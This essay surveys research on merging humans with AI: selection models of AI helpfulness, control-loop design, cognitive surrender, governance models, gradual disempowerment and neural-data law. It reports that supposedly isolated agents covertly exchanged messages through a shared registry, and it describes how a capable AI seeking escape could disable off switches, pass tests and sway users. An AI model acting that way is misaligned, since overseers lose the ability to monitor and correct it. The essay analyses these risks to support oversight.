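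The decline could also be slow. In simulations where people kept aiming some of their help after the controls ended, the average helpful share stayed at or above 87 per cent throughout the first human generation. It eventually fell to between 20 and 48 per cent, typically taking 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that level. Officials who checked a few decades after lifting the controls might therefore conclude that they had succeeded. Lo and Zhao want people to establish careful evaluation and targeted help before control ends, because helpful lineages that have become rare may take a long time to recover.

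Training might slow the erosion. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, the more experience an AI has had of people rewarding good conduct, the more task-only training it later takes to undo what it learned. The AI may still break rules well before its usual behaviour changes, and an AI that remembers only recent experience is easier to corrupt.

### How much weight the model can bear

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and they had no data to estimate the main quantities. Nobody has a record of shocks that destroyed every instance people didn't restore, so *p* could have almost any value. The length of an AI generation is also unclear, and changing it changes *p*/*c*, the maximum that restoration alone can achieve.

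They tested how much this uncertainty matters by drawing 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Under their baseline assumptions, which allow AI no self-repair, the helpful share exceeded the level people need in 2.4 per cent of combinations. Making one of four assumptions more favourable raised this to between 5.5 and 20 per cent, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7 per cent. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on numbers nobody knows, and none of these percentages is a probability of survival. However, self-repair is damaging across most of the baseline range. If AI could restore a tenth as much as people can, selection would favour no helpfulness in 95 per cent of the combinations.

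The equation for human growth assumes that self-directed AI harms people, without deriving that harm from effects on jobs, land or energy. This assumption is open to question, because an AI that wants to finance more copies has to earn money, usually by selling people something they want. If self-directed activity did no harm on balance, people could survive without any helpful instances. However, AI companies might come to trade mostly with one another and outbid people for electricity and land. The model can't be used to determine which view is right. The answer affects the extinction results but not the formula for *f*\*.

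The formula for *f*\* instead assumes that instances act independently, so that some are helpful while others aren't. If all the instances in a lineage act together, the lineage can't reduce its risk by having only some of them help, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the worked example without self-repair, 90 per cent accuracy would no longer favour any helpfulness, but accuracy above about 93 per cent would favour complete helpfulness. Real AI agents may well coordinate. Brennan and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents, each supposedly isolated, turned a shared software registry into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

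Lo and Zhao also usually assume that AI reaches its favoured behaviour immediately, although their simulations of ordinary selection show that this can take centuries. The true speed may lie in between. Their companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares ordinary selection with two faster processes. In one, AI passes on what it has learned. In the other, it also generates variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. This last process adapts fastest in the long run if learning works well enough. AI that improved itself this way might lose its helpfulness much sooner than in the simulations of ordinary selection, or gain it sooner if people rewarded it properly.

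### What a merge would do to the bargain

Integration could strengthen AI's need for people, as intended in the single-organism argument, and so keep h_A low. But AI's need for people favours helpfulness only if people can refuse to restore AI that treats them badly, and integration could make refusal very hard. Someone who remembers, speaks or moves with the help of an AI will want it working again as soon as possible, even if it has treated them badly. If everyone is in that position, people restore all AI alike, *s* falls to ½, and helping people no longer improves an AI's chance of being restored. People may therefore be worse off when neither side can live without the other than when AI needs them more than they need it.

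Lo and Zhao come close to this point in a separate calculation about people who can still manage without AI. This independence reduces human reproduction by a fraction *k* in normal times and is an advantage only when AI fails. If AI fails with probability *q* per human generation, selection favours an independent share of *q*/*k*, or everyone if *q* is at least *k*. Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to penalise AI is proportional to this share.

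In their example, *k* is 0.3 and at least 40 per cent of people must stay independent to keep compliance worthwhile for AI. Suppose each human generation spans 50 AI generations. If AI fails in one generation out of 100, selection favours independence for everyone. If it fails in one out of 500, the independent share is about 32 per cent, which is below the 40 per cent needed. The more reliable AI becomes, the less reason people have to keep the skills that let them control it. This could happen without genetic change, since people who never practise a skill lose it within their own lifetimes.

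If an implant worked with AI from several unrelated suppliers, its user could let a harmful one fail without losing the use of the implant. A basic mode that needed no AI would also allow this. These measures would keep people's help conditional, but they would also make the union less close than some proponents want.

None of this protects people once AI can restore itself, but rewards might. Lo and Zhao also consider a model in which people reward instances in normal times with data, hardware or money, and target these rewards as accurately as they target restoration. If the reward is worth a fraction *B* of an instance's normal output, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever *rB* ≥ *c*, whether or not the AI can repair itself. With 90 per cent accuracy and a 5 per cent cost of helping, *B* has to be at least 6.25 per cent. With a reward of 20 per cent, people got enough help in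 36 per cent of the random combinations, up from 2.4 per cent.

To pay such rewards, people would need to own enough of something that was of value to AI and that AI couldn't take. If every instance were helpful, 90 per cent would receive the reward, and people would pay about 5.6 per cent of the AI population's output. They could afford this while the AI economy was smaller than their own, but the payments would use up their entire income once it was about 18 times as large.

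## Control loops that leave people setting the goals

Lo and Zhao's rewards work only while people own things that AI wants. In 2026, several other researchers started with how the partnership is designed. They accept that people will work very closely with AI, and look for arrangements that still let people see what is happening, change the goal and stop the machine.

### What a controller needs

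In a control loop such as a thermostat, a person sets the goal by turning the dial, and the device does the sensing, comparing and acting. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses such a controller needs. Under his law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a controller with *R* possible responses to *D* possible disturbances can't reduce the number of different results below *D*/*R*, provided that no response gives the same result for two different disturbances.

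Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or hot, and the thermostat can only turn a heater on or off. It can keep the room comfortable on cold and mild days, but on hot days the room will be hot whatever it does. With three kinds of weather and two responses, there must be at least 3/2 kinds of result, so at least two. An air conditioner would add a third response, so the room could be comfortable every day.

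The same limit applies to a person working with an AI assistant. Suppose a charity manager uses one to write to donors. A draft may be fine or have one of seven faults, each needing a different correction. She has four buttons: send, shorten, make friendlier and make more formal. At least 8/4 = 2 kinds of letter will go out, so some will have faults. A text box would let her ask for any correction, but she would first have to notice the fault, which takes time and some knowledge of the donors.

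The manager doesn't have to match everything the AI can do. If she doesn't mind which of 100 synonyms it picks, she needs no response to that choice. Ashby's limit also doesn't apply to an off switch, because switching the AI off has the same result whatever it was doing. Stopping an AI is therefore much easier than steering it, if the switch works and people know when to use it. But the manager will be reluctant to use the switch, because she loses the AI's help whenever she does.

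### How control passes to the machine

People can set the goals of a control loop and still lose control of the rest of it, for example when an AI filters the information they see. If a building manager reads an AI's summary of 400 complaints and it omits the ten about a broken lift, she won't get the lift repaired, because she doesn't know it's broken, even though the decision is still hers.

*Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026), which argues for treating AI as part of the self, connects such filtering with a theory called System 0. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In System 0, AI selects and arranges information before either begins. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still lacks direct experimental support, but the filtering itself is familiar to anyone with a news feed.

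AI can also change what people want. Recommendation software estimates what users like, shows them more of it and learns from their clicks, which partly depend on what it showed them. A thermostat that worked this way could close the gap between a room at 17 degrees and a goal of 20 by getting the residents used to 17 instead of heating the room.

Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 150 actions while someone spends five minutes reading its log. A late correction can also do harm, as when someone turns up the heat on a shower that responds slowly and then gets scalded. If the agent has already fixed a fault, a person's late fix may create a new one.

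### Sharing one loop

Designers can try to give people a useful place in each part of the loop. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a person and an AI as running a single control loop together. They propose three qualities by which to judge it:

- **Input adequacy** means that the two have enough correct information between them. In emergency care, an algorithm may predict from health data what treatment a patient will need, while the staff know that she doesn't speak the local language and will need extra help.
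- **Reference consonance** means that their goals and methods don't contradict each other. A forum manager who wants to mentor newcomers will work at cross-purposes with software that rewards curt, punitive replies.
- **Output operativity** means that each enables the other to do something useful. "High tariff now" is accurate but doesn't help a householder much. An offer to lower the living room to 20 degrees for two hours, with the savings shown and one tap to accept, does.

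People who notice a shortfall often try to repair it. Users of COVID exposure apps, for example, added facts that the apps' risk scores left out, such as whether they had worn masks or been indoors. Good design makes such repairs easier. One automated insulin delivery system, similar to Clynes and Kline's blood-pressure loop, shows users its glucose reading and how much insulin is still active, so they can judge whether its information is correct.

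Reference consonance is the quality that matters most for the steering premise, but it doesn't require people's goals to prevail. Schrills and Franke say that someone who notices a contradiction may adjust the system's settings or their own stance. If the software led the forum manager to believe that newcomers deserve curt replies, the loop would become consonant because her goal had changed. To tell the two cases apart, designers would need to record whether the system or the person changed.

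Schrills and Franke present their model as a guide for designers and say that nobody has yet validated it as a theory of how people behave. They also leave open how far integration should go.

### Close coupling with weak feedback

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairings of people and AI by how capable the AI is, how much the two interact and how much control the person has through feedback. With an instrument, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, the person makes nearly all the decisions. In a cooperative pair, such as a writer and a language model, both contribute, but either could work alone. In an integrated pair, perception and decisions are spread across both. This group includes future brain implants and some people's current relationships with chatbots.

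Solé and colleagues then divide integrated pairs by how well human feedback controls the system. In a regulated pair, the person can still monitor, understand and restrain the whole system, and close contact lets corrections take effect quickly. In a dysregulated pair, which they call a "humanbot", the contact is just as close but the person's control has weakened, so errors and delusions grow.

Suppose someone wrongly suspects a colleague of plotting against them and talks to a chatbot about it every evening. If each conversation removes a fifth of the remaining suspicion, about a tenth will be left after ten evenings (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If the chatbot instead flatters them and each conversation increases the suspicion by a fifth, it will be about six times as strong after ten evenings (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). The faster link that Musk wants would speed up either process.

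This can happen to intelligent people too. Solé and colleagues mention loneliness, emotional difficulties and attachment to a chatbot that is always encouraging. They consider integrated pairs both the most scalable kind and the most fragile. Their diagram has no units, so users can't tell from it which kind of pair they are in, and someone whose judgement has suffered may be the last to notice.

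More would be at stake with an implant that wrote to the brain. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an experiment in which a language model stood in for a person's brain, and a second program read and altered its internal activity. Changes that suited the task improved the model's performance, but unsuitable changes reduced it by more. This is weak evidence about people, since a language model isn't a brain, and random changes to any well-tuned system tend to make it worse. But it is a reason to doubt that the good and bad effects of writing to a brain would cancel out.

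### Cognitive surrender

Gutoreva and colleagues go further than the other researchers in this group, arguing that constraining AI from outside can't make it safe because it is already part of how people direct their attention and make decisions. They want designers to treat person and AI as one thinking system in which each regulates the other. Their division of labour is close to Licklider's, with people setting the goals and AI doing much of the analysis.

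The danger they see in this arrangement is "cognitive surrender", a term from Shaw and Nave (2026) for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of maths students, distinguishes it from cognitive offloading. A student who uses a calculator for the arithmetic still decides how to solve the problem, while one who copies a chatbot's solution hands over the reasoning as well.

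In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same size, using the assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 15/(25 + 15) = 37.5 per cent of the time. Surrendering judgment to the AI can therefore improve accuracy on average, which helps to explain why people do it, but they lose the ability to catch its mistakes. Paying people to be accurate may not prevent this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

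People who rely on AI may also lose skills, or never acquire them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practise maths with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower when both groups then took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

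*Faster Completion, Less Learning* likewise found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent studying and how much they learned. The loss of learning varied with age and supervision. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not caused a similar loss. These results fit the idea of surrender, although a drop in learning doesn't show what students were thinking.

Experienced professionals may also lose skills after they start using AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The fall matters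 because a hospital would rely on these doctors if the AI failed. However, the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

Using AI less often wouldn't necessarily help. Gutoreva and colleagues distinguish delegating the wrong amount from delegating the wrong cases. Suppose an AI can answer only 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a person can answer only the other 50. If the person delegates half the questions at random, they will score about 50, although delegating the 50 the AI can answer would score 100.

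Gutoreva and colleagues suggest that AI should show its sources and uncertainty, let users compare sources, and prompt them to check when the stakes are high. These features are sensible, but they don't support the larger claim that mutual regulation can replace outside control. They object to ordinary supervision because AI agents carry out long tasks and can change how their supervisors think. An agent that changes how a supervisor thinks could also change how a partner thinks. Mutual regulation also lets the AI help regulate the person, so niplav's objection that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned applies here too.

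### A model of governed coexistence

Even a well-designed partnership needs institutions to govern it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI benefit each other, but only under rules that keep the exchange fair and let people undo mistakes and challenge decisions.

His mathematical model gives every person and AI a level of physical security, trust and social legitimacy, and gives each AI a level of development as well. These levels rise or fall so as to increase a total score, which adds up safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and freedom for AI to develop, and subtracts conflict. Reduced to a single number *x* for how well people and AI are doing together, the model has *x* changing at the rate

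*b* − *ax* − ν*x*³

where *b* is support from outside and ν limits growth. The important quantity is *a*, which adds together self-regulation, governance and the penalty for conflict, and subtracts the strength of mutual benefit. If *a* is positive, *x* settles at the same value wherever it starts. If *a* is negative, *x* may settle at different values depending on where it starts. More governance raises *a*, so it makes a single stable outcome more likely.

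Raising *a* also lowers the outcome, *x*. When growth is far from its limit, *x* settles near *b*/*a*. With *b* at 1, raising *a* from 1 to 4 cuts *x* from about 1 to 0.25. Stability therefore doesn't prove that things are going well. The penalty for conflict also raises *a*, so a society with more conflict could be more stable by this measure.

Chakraborty ran simulations with a simpler version that tracks human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict:

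| | Coexistence | Domination by AI | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

He also tried 1,225 combinations of starting values for AI development and governance. About 52 per cent led to coexistence, 41 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. AI's starting level mattered more than governance's, which suggests that rules work best if people adopt them before AI has pulled far ahead.

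Chakraborty says the simulations don't measure any real society. He also built in the assumption that governance restrains conflict, so the table can't be evidence that it does. More interestingly, too much governance can also fail. Recovery from a shock to governance took 85 time units in that setting, compared with at most 7.4 under moderate governance.

His measure of reciprocity is less convincing. It averages how well the AI supplies what a person needs and how well the person supplies what the AI needs, where 1 is a perfect match. If an AI gets everything it needs and gives nothing useful back, the score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two partners who each meet half of the other's needs get the same score, so the measure can't detect exploitation, which reciprocity is supposed to rule out.

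The equations include reversibility as a penalty on escalation. They have no term for the right to challenge a decision, which appears only among the design principles. There, Chakraborty says that people should be able to ask why an AI refused them a job or a service, what data it used and how to correct a mistake. Both conditions would help people refuse or undo what AI does. Reciprocity has the same weakness as Butler's conjecture, because it protects people only while AI depends on them.

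### Switches, practice, delays and settings

These frameworks are abstract, but they suggest features that a company or hospital could install now. The first is a usable off switch, which has to work without the AI's cooperation and leave the organisation able to carry on. A hospital could test both requirements by switching off its scheduling AI for one planned morning and seeing whether staff can still run the wards. Switching off an agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made, so Chakraborty also wants AI facing an uncertain outcome to prefer actions that people can pause or roll back.

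Staff can run the wards only if they keep their skills, which requires practice without the AI. Making doctors work without it one day a week might be bad for that day's patients. A better arrangement would be for the doctor to examine the images first and record a judgement, then let the AI look for anything missed. An experiment that Schrills and Franke cite supports this order. People who had to make an initial judgement or check key evidence over-relied on the AI less often than people who only received an explanation. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, so hospitals would have to keep testing doctors' unaided performance.

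Delaying only the decisions that could do serious damage can give people time to review them while an agent does most of its work at full speed. For example, an agent might be allowed to spend up to £100 at once and £500 a day, while anything larger waits 24 hours for a person's approval. The daily limit matters because the agent could otherwise split a large purchase into many small ones. If someone reviews the account every week, the agent can waste at most £3,500 without approval before they notice. The method suits purchases, hiring and changes to an AI's own permissions, but not defence against a cyberattack, where waiting a day could be worse than making a mistake.

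Finally, people could control the file in which an AI assistant records what they want. They could read it, edit it and move it to another company's AI, and the AI could propose changes but not make them. Schrills and Franke suggest a smaller version, with sliders for goals such as low cost or high quality and an explanation of each recommendation. Users could also compare the file with aims they wrote down a year earlier, much as experimenters could do with people who use Loom.

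All four features let people set goals and refuse or undo what an AI does. They would probably work well with an AI that was careless or badly informed. An AI that wanted to escape control and was much more capable than its users might disable the switch, pass the tests and persuade the users to approve its proposed changes.

### Control for each person but not for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, they argue, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI obeys its user. This could happen through a series of modest improvements in AI, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI.

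In a hypothetical country, everyone has an obedient AI assistant with a working off switch. Employers replace their staff with AI because their rivals do. Revenue from wage taxes, which once paid for most public spending, falls to almost nothing, and the government comes to depend on a few companies that own data centres. Those companies want cheap electricity and weak regulation, and ministers can't afford to refuse. All of this happens without any AI disobeying anyone, and a citizen who switches off their own assistant loses its help without changing the country's situation.

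*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. That makes an off switch especially hard to use, because there may never be a moment when pressing it is obviously right. The AI systems may also depend on one another. A mayor might be able to turn off the AI that runs the buses, but not if the hospital's AI has planned every shift around the bus timetable.

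*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, because an economic crisis, a war or a political backlash could interrupt AI's development and give people time to respond. But an interruption wouldn't by itself restore jobs or bargaining power they had already lost. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doesn't depend on progress being fast.

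Another reply is that people can use their individual control together. A law could require every employer to keep some human staff, much as chess tournaments ban engines. Voters could also apply the slow channel to public decisions, for example by requiring a long delay and a vote before a government hands an essential service to AI. Chakraborty's proposal to spread oversight among developers, employers, regulators, professions and the public would make it harder for one captured institution to give up all human control.

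This reply works only if those bodies can still act independently. If regulators, newspapers and political parties all rely on the same few AI systems for information and advice, spreading power among them achieves little. These bodies also need money and public support that don't come from the companies they oversee. Kulveit and colleagues think that prevention will take international coordination, major changes to institutions, and research that nobody has yet done. Citizens are in a much stronger position to demand these things while governments still depend on their work, taxes and votes.

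## Laws on neural data and brain devices

Governments have begun to regulate connections between brains and machines, mostly to keep brain recordings private and patients safe. Someone who joined with an AI would also need some say over that AI, and a way to disconnect without losing abilities they had come to rely on.

### A senator and his headset

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity (*Ley Núm. 21.383*, Diario Oficial de la República de Chile). The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It leaves the detailed rules to later laws, which must regulate how technology is used on people and give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

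Guido Girardi, one of the senators who proposed it, soon tested it in court. In March 2022 he received an Insight, a consumer headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity. He accepted the company's terms and recorded his brain activity using a free licence. Emotiv kept the recordings in its cloud, and he couldn't export them without paying for a better licence. He also complained that the company retained brain data for research even after a user closed their account.

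Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented, that he could have withdrawn his consent but never asked to, and that the dangers he listed were hypothetical. It argued that the research data were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chilean privacy law doesn't cover.

The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) overturned a lower court's decision and found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to mental integrity and privacy. It held that Emotiv needed his specific consent to scientific research, including the purpose of that research. Accepting the company's terms as a customer didn't count as this consent, and Emotiv still needed it even if the data was anonymized. The judges also thought that the authorities should examine this kind of device before it goes on sale.

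The judges' order was narrower than their reasoning. They ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings, and Chile's public health institute and customs service to assess the headset. Girardi had also wanted Emotiv to change its privacy policy and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it did, but the judges ordered neither. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist who founded the Neurorights Foundation, nevertheless told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the ruling was "of extreme historical importance", according to the Taipei Times (2023).

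The assessment changed little. The health institute had already told the lower court that the headset needed no authorisation. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the institute concluded in 2024 that the Insight wasn't a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use. A bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate, but a lower-house committee was still hearing from experts in April 2026. Chileans can therefore go to court after something goes wrong, but it is unclear which regulator, if any, would check a consumer headset beforehand.

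The ruling could still matter for the plan to train AI on brain recordings. A developer in Chile who wanted to reuse recordings from a game or a meditation app for research would probably have to ask the users for permission first.

### What counts as neural data

The American states that regulate neural data have mostly added it to existing privacy laws as a category of sensitive information. Their definitions differ considerably, as *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) shows for the first four states. Vermont and Delaware followed in 2026.

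| State | What the law covers | Main limit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Activity of the brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Applies only to data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone | August 2024 |
| California | The same, unless inferred from non-neural information | Stricter rules apply only when a company infers things about a person | January 2025 |
| Montana | The same, plus other data from neurotechnology | May bind only companies that handle genetic data | October 2025 |
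| Connecticut | Activity of the brain and spinal cord | Leaves out all other nerves | July 2026 |
| Vermont | Six general rights, including mental privacy | Contains no definitions, duties for companies or penalties | May 2026 |
| Delaware | Neural data, which companies may process only with opt-in consent | Treats inferences as sensitive only if they reveal or identify a sensitive category | January 2027 |

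Suppose a company sells three devices for estimating stress: a headset that records brain waves, a wristband that picks up nerve signals on their way to the hand, and a camera that watches the wearer's pupils. Under Connecticut's law, only the headset clearly produces neural data. California's definition probably also covers the wristband. Montana's law explicitly excludes pupil dilation, although the camera may reveal the same stress. Colorado's law might cover none of the devices, because it applies to data used to identify people, and companies rarely use such data that way.

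Merge's ultrasound would be another hard case. It detects changes in blood volume, from which software infers neural activity. A lawyer could argue that blood flow is non-neural information, so California's definition excludes anything inferred from it. A court might well reject this argument because the purpose of the scan is to measure the brain, but users shouldn't have to win that dispute to be protected.

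Where these laws apply, they rely mainly on consent. Connecticut generally bars companies from processing neural data unless this is reasonably necessary or the customer expressly agrees, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). The magazine considers Montana's consent rules the most extensive among the first four states. But if Victory is right about which companies Montana's law binds, those rules may apply to almost no makers of brain devices.

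Vermont's law lost most of its protections before it reached the governor. The Machine Herald (2026) described a bill that required written consent, made companies destroy data within ten days of a user withdrawing consent, and banned "conscious bypass", meaning the use of a BCI to manipulate someone's brain without their awareness. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) adds that the bill would have let individuals sue. The final text, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), contains none of these provisions. It recognises a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology and to choose how to do so, which is close to what someone leaving a merge with AI would need, but it doesn't require companies to make leaving possible. An advisory council has until January 2027 to suggest definitions and further protections.

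California also considered a stronger bill, which would have limited companies to using BCI data for its original purpose and required them to delete it afterwards (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Brain-computer interfaces*, 2025). The bill failed in February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB44*).

### Congress and the FDA

No federal law specifically protects neural data. The Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act, which three Democratic senators proposed in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study how companies use such data and recommend rules. Passing it would therefore produce a report before any new protection for users. The Machine Herald listed the bill as still awaiting action in April 2026. According to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the commission can currently act only against unfair or deceptive practices, and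 medical privacy law doesn't cover most consumer devices.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more power over implants. A company needs the FDA's permission before testing a high-risk implant in people, and the participants must give informed consent. To sell the implant, the company usually must provide reasonable assurance that the implant is safe and effective for a stated use, such as letting paralysed people control a computer. If the implant's software keeps learning, the company must also specify which settings may change automatically and which changes need new permission, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*.

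The FDA judges a device by its stated use, which creates two gaps. Once a device is approved, American doctors may generally use it for other purposes, although the company can't advertise them. A willing surgeon might therefore give a healthy person an implant that the agency had assessed only for paralysis. And a company that sells a low-risk headset for relaxation or concentration may avoid FDA review, much as Emotiv avoided review in Chile.

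Some advocates of enhancement want to loosen these rules. But the FDA weighs a device's benefits to patients against its risks, and it has no obvious way to count a smaller chance of losing control of AI as a benefit.

### UNESCO, China and the European Union

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to require explicit consent, protect mental privacy and be especially careful with non-medical uses, including enhancement, as Infobae's *Neuroderechos* (2026) summarises. It advises against non-medical use by children, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using brain devices to monitor productivity or build profiles of their staff. A Recommendation isn't binding. Governments are supposed to put it before their national authorities and report on what they have done, but UNESCO can't fine anyone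 for ignoring it.

China is promoting BCIs and setting ethical limits at the same time. In 2024, the science ministry published guidelines for BCI research that call for informed consent and ethical review and put restoring lost abilities ahead of enhancing healthy people. They are meant for researchers and ethics committees and don't give users a new right to sue. In 2025, seven government bodies issued an industrial plan that aims for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and internationally competitive companies by 2030. It also encourages devices that monitor alertness in dangerous work such as mining. These devices could save lives, but miners may find it hard to refuse a headset that both the state and their employer want them to wear.

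The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating what an AI does with a connection to the brain. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as a technology that could make such manipulation easier. The ban applies to companies that supply or use AI in the EU, except for military purposes. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

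The requirement of significant harm leaves out many cases. If the software that interpreted a user's brain signals slightly favoured its maker's products, each misreading might cost the user only a few euros. The effect on the user's habits over ten years could be large, but a regulator would have to prove it using records that the company holds.

The Act also bans most AI that infers people's emotions at work or in school. But its preamble doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban wouldn't stop an employer from using a headset that only detects tiredness. AI in many medical devices will face further duties, including human oversight, because the Act classes it as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

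### Do brains need rights of their own?

Supporters of "neurorights" think existing law has a gap because it protects people when they express a thought, but legislators never expected a company to record brain activity before a person had expressed anything. Infobae traces the idea to two papers from 2017. In one, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno warned that neuroscience could affect privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity. In the other, Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues asked for protection of privacy, identity, agency and equality. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislators, describes the state laws as critical steps towards protecting consumers.

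One group of critics replies that older rights already provide most of this protection. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri examine doubts about Chile's reform that go back to the legislative debate, and Stanford Law School reports the view that ordinary privacy law could have justified much of the ruling against Emotiv. The ruling gives these critics some support, because the court based its central point about consent on an older law on medical research, and one of the two rights it found violated was the general right to privacy.

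Victory makes a different criticism, that "neural data" is the wrong thing to regulate. Heart rate, breathing, sweat and tone of voice can together reveal someone's emotions as well as a brain recording can, or better, so a law that protects only brain recordings leaves this information exposed. But a broad enough definition of neural data would include every keystroke, because typing also depends on nerves. Victory adds that special laws for the brain encourage people to believe that devices can read minds. Pedro Maldonado, a neuroscientist on UNESCO's expert committee, told la diaria that present technology can't determine precisely what someone is thinking, but he still wants rules before it improves.

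The critics seem to be right about recordings. It would make more sense to regulate what companies infer about people, whatever the source. Delaware's new law moves in that direction. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, the law treats an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to reveal or identify something in a sensitive category.

The case for a right to mental integrity is stronger when a device alters brain activity than when it only records it. Privacy law barely covers ultrasound that reduces a craving. Medical law requires consent to the treatment, but a patient might consent in January and receive a software update in June that changes how the device affects their mood. A right to mental integrity could give the patient grounds to object to the update. The right would help more if legislators also required the company to explain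 such changes in advance and let users keep the old version.

### Who controls the AI?

These laws give people some control over the data a company collects, but almost none over the goals of the AI that receives it. Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate any AI that might use it. A person in California could limit what a company does with their brain recordings but still have no say in how the company trains the AI connected to their implant.

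*Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests rules that would go further. One would require the implant or a nearby device to decode brain signals, so that only the finished command left the user's control. If someone silently composed an insulting reply and then decided against it, the company's servers would never receive the draft. Another would allow commercial devices to decode signals only from the areas that control movement, unless the patient gave informed consent to more. The best speech implants already work this way, so patients would lose little.

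Both rules would make it harder to misuse recordings. They would also prevent much of what Musk hopes for, since finished commands would give an AI little more information about its user than typed ones. Neither rule covers what the AI sends back. The essay's proposal on brain stimulation is more useful for that. It would require the AI to stay within limits approved in advance, and the company to keep every earlier version of the software so that doctors could restore one that worked. But a doctor can set a safe range for voltage much more easily than for ideas, so the proposal would protect a patient with tremor better than someone whose implant supplied an AI's reasoning.

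### When the maker leaves

People with retinal implants have already lost support because a company withdrew. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, which sent images from a camera to electrodes in the eye and gave some blind people a crude form of sight. The FDA approved it in 2013. The company stopped making its retinal implants in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year. Strickland and Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022) that more than 350 people had received its implants. One Dutch user lost his artificial vision when his external processor broke, and he had to find a replacement himself.

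FDA approval didn't prevent this, because the agency assesses the device and doesn't require the company to promise lifelong support. The risk would be much larger for a merge, which is supposed to last for decades. If a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of failing or dropping its product, the chance that it still supports an implant after 40 years is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent.

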